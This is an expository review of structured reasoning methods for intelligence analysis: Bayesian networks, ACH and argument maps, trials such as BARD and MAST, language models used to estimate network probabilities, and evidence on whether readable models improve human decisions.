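For example, an analyst might want to know whether a chemical site is a weapons plant. About one in five similar sites has turned out to make weapons, so she starts with a prior of 0.2. She then receives two reports that it is. She judges that a source would report this with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Each report is therefore four times as likely if the site is a weapons plant as if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

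To update, she multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The first report raises them to 1, a probability of 0.50. If the second report is independent, it raises them to 4, a probability of 0.80.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Of 1,000 such sites, 200 are weapons plants. The first source would correctly report 160 of them as weapons plants and wrongly report 160 of the other 800, so half of the sites it reports are weapons plants. A second, independent source would also report 128 of those 160 plants and 32 of the 160 other sites, so 80 percent of the sites reported by both sources are weapons plants.

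Now suppose that both reports came from one informant who had sold his story to two services. The second report would then cover exactly the same 320 sites as the first, and the probability would stay at 0.50. The two cases have different diagrams:

- Independent reports: weapons plant → report A, and weapons plant → report B.
- One informant: weapons plant → informant's claim → reports A and B.

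In a written assessment, "two sources report" could mean that B reported independently or that B repeated A. Whoever draws the diagram has to choose between them, and a reviewer can see the choice and ask what supports it. If the analyst isn't sure, she can include that doubt in the model. An even chance that B merely repeats A lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, and a one-in-ten chance lowers it to about 0.75.

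### Two causes of one effect

A node with two incoming arrows needs a larger table. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, give the example of a delayed journey, where the chance of traffic is 40 percent and the chance of rain is 80 percent:

| Traffic | Rain | Probability of delay |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 |
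| Yes | Yes | 0.96 |

If someone arrives late, the probability that there was traffic rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If we then learn that it rained, the probability of traffic falls to 0.52, because rain accounts for much of the delay. This is called explaining away, and people find it hard to do in their heads. An analyst might take a new power line as a sign of a weapons plant and then fail to lower her estimate of the probability of a plant enough when she learns that an aluminium smelter is opening next door.

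If the arrows represent causes, the network can also predict the effect of an action. Travelling at an hour with no traffic would cut the chance of a delay from 67 to 48 percent.

### Argument maps

Analysts have simpler ways to set out their reasoning. An argument map is a tree with the conclusion at the top and reasons and objections below it:

- The site is a weapons plant.
  - Reason: report A says so.
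  - Reason: report B says so.
    - Objection: B may come from the same informant as A.
  - Objection: a farm-supply company owns the site.
    - Reply: the government has used such companies as fronts before.

This map needs no numbers, and anyone can read it. It also shows why a link holds, as in the last line, whereas an arrow in a network needs a written note to do that. But the map doesn't include a prior or the strength of each reason, so a reader who sees the objection to report B can't tell whether it should lower the probability to 0.75 or 0.50.

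### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from looking only for support for the explanation they already favour. The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Here is a small matrix for the chemical site, with ratings from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent):

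| Evidence | Weapons plant | Pesticide factory |
|---|---|---|
| Report A says it makes weapons | +1 | −1 |
| Report B says it makes weapons | +1 | −1 |
| A farm-supply company owns it | −1 | +2 |
| It has armed guards | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | −2 |

The guards fit both hypotheses equally well, so the analyst removes that row. She then adds up only the negative ratings, on the principle that evidence can rule out a hypothesis more reliably than it can confirm one. The weapons plant has less evidence against it, so it ranks first. Finally, she checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings, and lists future signs that would change her mind.

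A network for the same evidence requires one more number. Suppose a weapons plant is half as likely as a pesticide factory to have such an owner. The probability that the site is a weapons plant is then 0.67 if the reports are independent and 0.33 if they share an informant. The matrix matches the network only if the reports are independent, and the analyst can't determine from the matrix whether they are.

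The matrix has no row for the prior either. If only one similar site in 20 made weapons, the probability would be 0.30 even with independent reports, but the matrix would be the same. The rating of +2 for the pesticide factory also doesn't affect the result, because positive ratings don't count.

Some users have moved closer to Bayes's theorem. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that the UK Defence Intelligence manual has analysts ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. A conditional probability table requires the same judgment. Analysts then turn their answers into scores and add them up, which still leaves out the prior probability of each hypothesis and any dependence between items of evidence.

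### Trials with analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. A random half took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it. The rest worked however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. They were told how common each fact was in each tribe, and that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes's theorem gives the second-largest tribe a probability of 46 percent and the largest 31 percent.

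| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each fact separates the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 60% | 4% |

Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The training changed how analysts worked, and the last two rows show habits that most managers would want. But it didn't make their answers noticeably better, and analysts who used ACH were far less likely to consider the tribes' sizes, which the method doesn't cover. The conclusions of analysts who used ACH matched their earlier working in only 64 percent of cases, while all 16 of the other analysts whose working could be compared were consistent.

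With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, so the trial tested ACH as analysts practise it. The problem also supplied all four hypotheses, so the trial couldn't have detected whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would have overlooked, which may be its main benefit.

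Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates a less tidy task, six criminal cases in which the evidence was described in words such as "likely" and came from informants of differing reliability. They checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. The ACH group did no better than the control group on any of these checks. It also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as support for whichever one the evidence mentioned.

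They also describe an experiment from *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) that bears on the two reports about the chemical site. People using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The paper also tested a method based on Bayes's theorem, and neither method improved accuracy or handled the correlated evidence properly. An analyst using Bayes's theorem therefore also needs some way to represent the overlap.

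Simpler training in probability may help more. Karvetski and Mandel cite an earlier study in which only 53 percent of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated as more probable. After brief training with trees of counts, similar to the example of 1,000 sites above, the share rose to 83 percent.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, makes the related criticism that Heuer and his collaborator Randolph Pherson attributed analytic failures to emotion and psychological bias and neglected errors of logic. An analyst with no preference between the hypotheses could still make such an error by counting one informant twice.

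Most of the evidence on argument maps comes from students. A 2007 review by Claudia Alvarez Ortiz found that a one-semester university course using the maps raised critical-thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. That is a respectable gain, but a semester is a long time for an analyst to spend away from work, and a critical-thinking test doesn't measure whether her assessments prove correct. Dhami and colleagues describe a trial with 20 students that added structured arguments to ACH. The students stated their assumptions more explicitly and their reasoning was easier to repeat, but it's unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

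### BARD

The largest test of Bayesian networks for this kind of work came from CREATE, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. CREATE funded four academic teams to develop software to help groups reason. One team built BARD, which guides people with no background in probability through drawing a network, filling in its tables and writing a report.

Cruz and colleagues first tested a version of the software for individuals on 59 members of the public. Over two days, the participants worked through three problems about uncertain evidence, 29 using the software and 30 using a word processor and general advice on reasoning. Markers awarded points for correct probabilities and for explaining them. The software group earned 48 percent of the points and the other group 32 percent, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. On the questions that required a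 probability as the answer, the scores were 48 and 20 percent, a difference of 1.62 standard deviations. The software group also had two more hours of training, which may account for some of the difference.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, then tested the full system, in which people work in teams. Members draw their own networks, see one another's anonymously, comment and revise. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to pool knowledge without letting the most senior or stubborn person dominate. Of 256 volunteers, 198 formed 25 BARD teams and 58 worked alone with Google's office software and some training in pen-and-paper methods. The differences below are in standard deviations of the individuals' scores:

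| Problem | BARD teams, share of points | Individuals, share of points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 57% | 27% | 1.6 |
| Kernel error (explaining away), part 1 | 47% | 23% | 2.2 for both parts |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 62% | 18% | |
| Cyberattack (dependent evidence), part 1 | 23% | 10% | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 34% | 19% | |

These are very large effects, and IARPA had asked for an effect of only 0.25 at this stage. But the experiment compared BARD teams with individuals and did not test teams that used ordinary software. About five people were active in each BARD team. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five individual reports will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. A group that submitted its best member's report could therefore have achieved most of the difference on the cyberattack problem without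 drawing a network.

Korb and colleagues suggest that teamwork added to the benefit of the networks, since the effect was about twice as large as in the trial with individuals. That is possible, but the BARD teams earned a smaller share of the points (41 percent) than the people who had used the software alone. The effect was larger because the comparison group in the team trial earned only 17 percent, much less than the comparison group in the individual trial. Participants were recruited and paid differently in the two trials, so comparing the results can't show whether teamwork added to the benefit. The smaller trial is stronger evidence for the networks themselves because nobody in it worked in a team.

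About half the volunteers dropped out of the larger trial, at similar rates in both groups. Volunteers did not have to be analysts, and the researchers chose problems that suit Bayesian networks. IARPA had planned an independent test of all four CREATE systems, but so many volunteers left that the test ended early with no usable results.

The most important limit is that the problems stated the probabilities exactly. People had to find the right structure and combine the numbers, and the low scores on dependent evidence show that this was hard. But they never had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as whether an informant would be wrong 20 or 40 percent of the time.

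### Numbers from people

An analyst usually has to estimate such numbers herself, which is the most common objection to Bayesian networks. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator. The network computes what follows from the analyst's beliefs, but it can't correct those beliefs if they are wrong.

One reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the numbers and seeing whether the conclusion holds. For the two reports on the chemical site, before the ownership evidence, it gives these probabilities of a weapons plant:

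| Prior | One informant behind both reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Wrongly treating the reports as independent has the same effect as raising the prior from 0.2 to 0.5. Colleagues might argue over whether the prior should be 0.2 or 0.3, but asking the office that handles the sources whether the reports are independent would matter more.

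The analyst can also learn which estimates need the most care. With one informant, raising the chance of a correct report from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the result only from 0.50 to 0.53, while lowering the chance of a false report from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it to 0.67. She should therefore spend her time estimating how often such informants are wrong about innocent sites.

Another reply is to combine several people's estimates. Karvetski and colleagues found large gains in accuracy from averaging people's probabilities and from adjusting them to be consistent. For example, if an analyst gives three competing hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, they add up to 1.2, and subtracting 0.067 from each brings the sum to 1. These corrections work on judgments made without any diagram, so an agency could adopt them immediately.

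Averaging cancels errors only if people make different ones. If five analysts all treat the two reports as independent, each answers 0.80, and the average is also 0.80. Comparing diagrams is a better way to catch such a mistake. In an earlier experiment by the BARD team, people who saw networks attributed to other members of their group improved their own by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

### Large tables

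Even willing experts can run out of patience when filling in the probability tables of a Bayesian network. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Many of the rows describe combinations that no expert has ever seen. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) identifies filling in these tables as the main reason such networks have been adopted slowly.

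A shortcut called noisy-OR needs only one number for each cause. In the example of the delayed journey, traffic alone fails to cause a delay 10 percent of the time and rain alone fails 40 percent. If they act separately, both fail 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent of the time, which gives the 0.96 in the last row. Ten causes then need ten numbers instead of 1,024. The shortcut is wrong where causes matter only in combination, like the low price and roundabout route in the customs example, so somebody has to check that the causes act separately.

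A large network is also harder to read. An analyst can check each table, but she can't work out in her head how 30 nodes combine, so in Lipton's terms the network is decomposable but no longer simulatable. BARD includes a program that describes in words how the evidence affects the conclusion. Korb and colleagues say this early version of the program apparently had limited effect on the reports.

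### False precision

A neat diagram showing a probability of 0.80 can look more certain than the guesses it is based on. The analyst can reduce this risk by reporting a range. If the informant's likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 8, the probability of a weapons plant is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a minister should hear both figures. BARD has tools for entering ranges, but the trials didn't test them.

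A range doesn't help if the diagram omits something important. Karvetski and Mandel cite the informant code-named Curveball, whose invented claims about biological weapons formed a significant part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. An analyst could add a node for whether an informant like him is making up his claims, and assign it a probability. If she doesn't think to add the node, sensitivity analysis will vary only the numbers already in the diagram, and the range may be narrow and wrong. The diagram does make it easier for a colleague to notice the missing node.

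### Networks drafted by language models

Experts are scarce and filling in the tables is tedious, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took 80 published networks from fields such as medicine and finance, kept the arrows and removed the numbers. They then asked several language models questions such as how likely lung cancer is in a smoker, and compared the answers with the published tables.

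Most of the models came closer to the published tables than a baseline that gave every possible answer the same probability. Asking about each answer separately usually worked better than asking for all the probabilities at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be overconfident. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their makers' ordinary models. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better.

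The estimates were most useful as a starting point to combine with real cases. If a language model gives an answer the probability q, and the answer occurred in c of n real cases, the combined estimate is

p = (αq + c)/(α + n)

where α is the number of cases that the language model's opinion is worth. Suppose it estimates that informants falsely report weapons at 20 percent of innocent sites, and the agency sets α to 10. The agency's own files contain five sites that proved innocent, and informants had reported weapons at three of them. The combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 33 percent. With one informant, the probability that the chemical site is a weapons plant falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

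In the tests by Nafar and colleagues, combining the language model's estimates with three cases produced better tables than 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the tables were better without the estimates. The researchers also used the networks to classify cases in nine real datasets. When an algorithm had found the networks' arrows, adding the estimates to ten cases raised the average macro F1 from 0.63 to 0.70. But the algorithm had used the full data to find those arrows, which an agency with ten cases wouldn't have.

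The estimates were much less reliable without any data. They averaged 0.57 on those networks, where guessing scores 0.50. On a dataset of votes in the US House of Representatives they scored 0.24, far below guessing, while a network fitted to the full data scored 0.94. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating equal probabilities doesn't qualify a language model for high-stakes work, and that the models may have seen some of the published networks in training. An agency's own questions are less likely to have answers on the internet, so the agency should expect worse results until it has tested the model on cases it has already resolved.

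Other researchers give the language model a larger role. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) has it propose the network's arrows, with or without data. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* uses it as a panel of survey respondents, since it can play many people and answer thousands of questions cheaply. But a thousand experts simulated by one language model are closer to one informant who files a thousand reports than to a thousand real experts, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

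*ANCHOR* (2026) builds a new network for each question with two competing answers. It adds hidden nodes for factors that depend on one another, the kind of node needed to represent the shared informant, and gets the probabilities from the language model. Its formula then treats the two answers as equally likely at the start. For the chemical site, the prior would be 0.5 and the final probability 0.80, even if the network correctly showed one informant behind both reports. An agency using such a method would have to replace the 0.5 with the real prior.

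It would also have to establish whether the two reports came from the same informant. A language model may detect phrases that the reports share, but a careful service rewrites its reports to protect the informant, which can remove those phrases. Only someone with access to both services' source records can say whether the diagram needs one informant or two.

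## Do people judge better with a model they can read?

The case for readable models depends on the assumption that people use what they can see. A colleague can spot a missing informant in a Bayesian network, or a bad row in a points table, only if she studies the diagram or table. Researchers have often tested the assumption on paid volunteers, but rarely on people who do intelligence or security work.

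### What would count as success

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 of the customs unit's flags, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. She decides correctly when she accepts a right flag or rejects a wrong one.

| How the analyst treats flags | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of all flags | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Accepts 90% of all flags | 36 | 6 | 42 |
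| Accepts 90% of right flags and 40% of wrong ones | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Only the third analyst can tell good flags from bad. The second just agrees with the model more often than the first, and makes fewer correct decisions as a result. But if 80 of the 100 flags were right, the same increase in agreement would raise the number of correct decisions from 62 to 74. When a model is usually right, an explanation can improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model more often.

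A fair test therefore has to measure how often people reject the model when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. The first rate should be higher, and a readable model helps if it widens the gap.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of correct decisions about whether to follow it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, there was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

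### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of readable models. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Some people were given a version with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others a version with eight. Within each group, half could see the weights and half saw only the prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

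In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so it was readable in Lipton's strict sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. They would have done better to follow the model, since it was more accurate alone than people who adjusted its predictions.

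The last two apartments were a test of whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they made worse estimates than people with a black box. People with no model did better than either group.

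The other experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
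| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice unusual apartments, and the results fit this account. The effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's price. So it can't have arisen only because people who could read the model guessed its high price correctly and then stuck to that number. The warning is weaker evidence than it looks, since it told people which apartments to distrust.

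The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and worked out which apartment would expose the error, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights did not help people price one apartment after another, but it was very useful for finding faults in advance. For the customs unit, this suggests that a points table may do more good when an official is deciding whether to approve the system than when an analyst is working through dozens of flags a day.

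### Does an explanation add accuracy or only agreement?

Most other experiments give people a black box with a post-hoc explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the prediction alone. For example, if people with the prediction alone averaged 70 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding the explanation would raise the average to 70.9 percent.

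Even that may overstate the gain. It was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference among lists of important features, similar past cases, and descriptions of what would change the prediction. Most of the studies tested post-hoc methods, so the result is mainly evidence against explained black boxes and tells us little about rule lists.

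In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people's accuracy barely changed when the AI explained its predictions, but they relied on it more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw predictions without explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them, and proposes offering explanations only when a user's trust is low.

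Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reexamined 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, and only ten studies told any participants the right answers.

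A person and an AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people had explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Feedback could plausibly help, because an explanation is easier to judge after seeing whether predictions with similar explanations were right. But feedback on ordinary cases may not be enough. The apartment volunteers had learned the true prices of ten apartments and still missed the model's error on an unusual one.

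Berger and colleagues expect late or noisy feedback to hinder learning. An analyst who forecasts coups may wait years to find out whether a forecast was right, whereas customs officers who open a crate get feedback on their judgment within the hour.

### What analysts and officials ask for

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts for their 2021 conference paper, *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*. Each analyst described a memorable task from start to finish and then checked a diagram of the steps. The analysts worked on subjects as different as cyber threats and shipping, but they reasoned in similar ways. They noticed something unusual, used intuition to form a provisional story, followed lines of inquiry to test it, and had colleagues challenge the result. Four of the six described keeping an audit trail back to the original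 reports.

According to Hepenstal and colleagues, analysts learn what is normal largely by reading reports, which lets them notice what isn't. If a program extracts the facts and analysts stop reading, they may lose the ability to recognize an odd case. This is a drawback of having a language model fill in the customs unit's points table. Officers could still read the table, but if they no longer read invoices, they might not notice a crate that the table handles badly. Six interviews can't show how large the effect is.

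The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, has published two reports on the subject. The first, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), identified sorting and prioritising large amounts of data as the most promising use of machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report found that technical explanations of machine learning tend to focus on mathematics. It recommended tailoring them to the user's expertise, much as the CREST guidelines do.

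*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present AI-based findings to senior decision-makers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a threat to an election using invented output from a plausible classifier.

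All the officials were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of uninterpretable models and wanted corroboration from interpretable sources. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to determine its cause. Yet only a minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and tested the model. Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts assess those details themselves and condense them into a single confidence rating, with more information available on request. A minister would then never see the points table, so the analyst is the one who would need to be able to read it.

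The exercise recorded what officials wanted but didn't test whether getting it would improve their decisions. People's stated confidence in a model can be a poor guide to how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but didn't follow it any more closely.

### Trials of the Multisource AI Scorecard Table

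Two American trials did measure performance. They used the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which applies the nine analytic standards of Directive 203 to AI systems. According to *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), a system gets 0 to 3 points for each standard, such as how well it describes its sources or uncertainty.

For *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues built two tools, each in a full version designed to score well on MAST and a basic version closer to a black box. In the first trial, 146 US airport security officers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The full version added the tool's confidence, a check of the identity card's expiry date, and a page of details about the tool's performance.

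In the second trial, 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security searched fictional news reports for a terrorist plot. They had about an hour to write a 250-word report, which four researchers marked against the known answer. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's design. Both versions of the tool summarised the news, but only the full one let analysts open the original documents, filter topics and read about how the system worked.

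| | Officers, full version | Officers, basic version | Analysts, full version | Analysts, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| MAST rating by users (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

The full versions received clearly higher MAST ratings. The officers also trusted the full version more and thought it less risky. Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. The officers' result is compatible with no gain or with a gain of about 4 points. The analysts' trial was so small that it could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly 1.2 standard deviations.

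The face-matching program was right about 60 percent of the time on difficult pairs and more than 95 percent on easy ones, and the officers saw equal numbers of each. The program would have got about 78 percent right on its own, so the officers did not improve its accuracy with either version. They had recorded their own judgment before seeing the program's, a step that seemed to help in the third apartment experiment.

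Salehi and colleagues conclude that MAST is useful for designing systems that people will trust, but acknowledge that high ratings may not improve performance. This matters to an agency because officers who trust a program more without getting better at spotting its errors may accept more of its mistakes. MAST ratings rose and fell with trust ratings, but the same people gave both after using the tool, so anyone who liked it could have scored it highly on everything. MAST is still a sensible checklist of what a system should tell its users.

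### From volunteers to analysts

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that experts, or models such as rule lists, might produce different results. Their volunteers earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy, whereas an analyst has to defend her conclusion to colleagues. After years of reading customs files, she may also notice a strange crate without being warned. *Knowing (not) to know* offers some support for optimism about experts. In two experiments, experts made predictions and could hand any task to an AI. Those who had seen explanations of the AI's logic became better at judging their own performance.

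Time pressure probably has the opposite effect. Officers took 13.3 seconds per pair with the full version of the face-matching tool, against 11.3 otherwise. Cohen and colleagues report that analysts with the full news tool needed about ten minutes more, although with so few people this could be chance. Neither trial put people under severe time pressure. An officer with 20 seconds per name, as one of Abraham's sources described, would have little time to read even a short points table.

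The harm caused by showing people a model's weights in the apartment experiments may therefore not carry over to analysts. The more general finding probably does carry over, because the trials with security staff also suggest that people don't automatically catch more errors when they have more information. But those trials added information to black boxes. None of these experiments compared a points table with an equally accurate black box among trained analysts.

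The customs unit could run that comparison on 100 old flags whose outcomes it knows, 40 right and 60 wrong. One group of analysts would see the points table, and another would see only the score. Suppose the group with only the score rejects 30 of the wrong flags and 8 of the right ones. If the group with the table rejects 39 wrong flags and still 8 right ones, the table has helped. If that group rejects 39 wrong flags and 14 right ones, the table has mostly made analysts more likely to reject any flag, and the unit would have to weigh nine fewer wasted searches against six more missed shipments.

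## What can take the place of interpretability when no transparent model is good enough?

Sometimes an agency's best interpretable model still misses too much. To find missile launchers in satellite images, for example, the agency may need a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. Even Rudin's proposed ban would permit the network in that case, because no interpretable model performs equally well. The agency still has to decide what evidence would justify relying on the network.

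### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that good test results can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments with convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed far more tissue than they needed to, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it. London concludes that where people know little about causes, they should put careful testing ahead of explanation. If a hospital prefers a simpler but less accurate model, some patients' illnesses will go undiagnosed.

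London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. London argues that regulators should approve each model for one stated use and test it for that use, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, rather than require it to be readable. London warns that readable models can encourage misuse because people mistake the patterns they see for causes. The researchers who recommended partial democracy for Côte d'Ivoire based on a readable table made this mistake. But a hospital has to know about the asthma pattern before it can rule out using the model to decide who needs care, and reading a model is one way to find such a pattern.

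Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve that end. ProPublica, for example, compared COMPAS's false alarms by race without seeing the formula. According to Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares a causal account of a neural network to a person who explains an answer by describing how their neurons fired. The description could be accurate without giving any reason to believe the answer.

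Krishnan's approach is useful because an analyst wants several things from a readable model, and testing provides only some of them. She can learn from test results how often the model is wrong, but not whether a crate's score already reflects what a partner service has just reported about the freight forwarder, so she may still count the same evidence twice.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu say in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people trust paracetamol, which scientists still don't fully understand, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. They also argue that understanding a rule isn't enough to trust it, and give the example of a clear rule for allocating donor organs that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and ethically justifiable even if nobody can explain it. This standard is harder to apply to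 an intelligence agency, which often tests its models in secret. At a minimum, the people who test a model should not work for the office that wants to use it.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that the results of drug trials carry over to new patients better than the results of model tests carry over to new hospitals. During development, one network outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many photographs it couldn't grade. Other networks diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many relied on things like text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

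Intelligence agencies have the same problem and two more. First, an army may hide its launchers differently once it learns that someone is finding them, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to a new scanner. Second, an agency that labels a man a courier may never find out whether he was one, though hospitals usually learn what happened to their patients. DiMolfetta reports that the CIA intends to "course correct" as it adopts AI, but it can do that only where it discovers its errors.

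*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends using algorithms that nobody can follow, but asks for more evidence than a high score. It discusses a network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUC of 0.954. When its developers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because accuracy on a set of photographs doesn't establish a scientific link between faces and crime. He would also look at the methods behind an algorithm, the expertise of its developers and the standards of their field. A similar problem arises when an agency's test labels come from a watch list, since a high score then shows only that the model agrees with the list.

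### Outputs that an analyst can check

The need for test results depends on whether someone can check each output directly:

| Output | How to check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| This image contains a launcher | Look at the image | Within minutes |
| This company registered in May | Read the register | Within minutes |
| This crate holds contraband | Open the crate | Within hours |
| Fighting will increase next month | Wait and count | Next month |
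| This phone belongs to a courier | Investigate the owner | After months, if ever |
| The president intends to invade | No direct way | Perhaps never |

If a model marks a launcher in an image, the analyst can look at that spot and decide for herself. She uses the model to choose where to look, so she doesn't need to know how it works. Similarly, if a language model copies facts from documents into a points table, she can check them against the documents. But she can't directly check a forecast that a president intends to invade. Even if no invasion follows, the forecast may have been right at the time, because the president may have changed his mind or a public warning may have deterred him.

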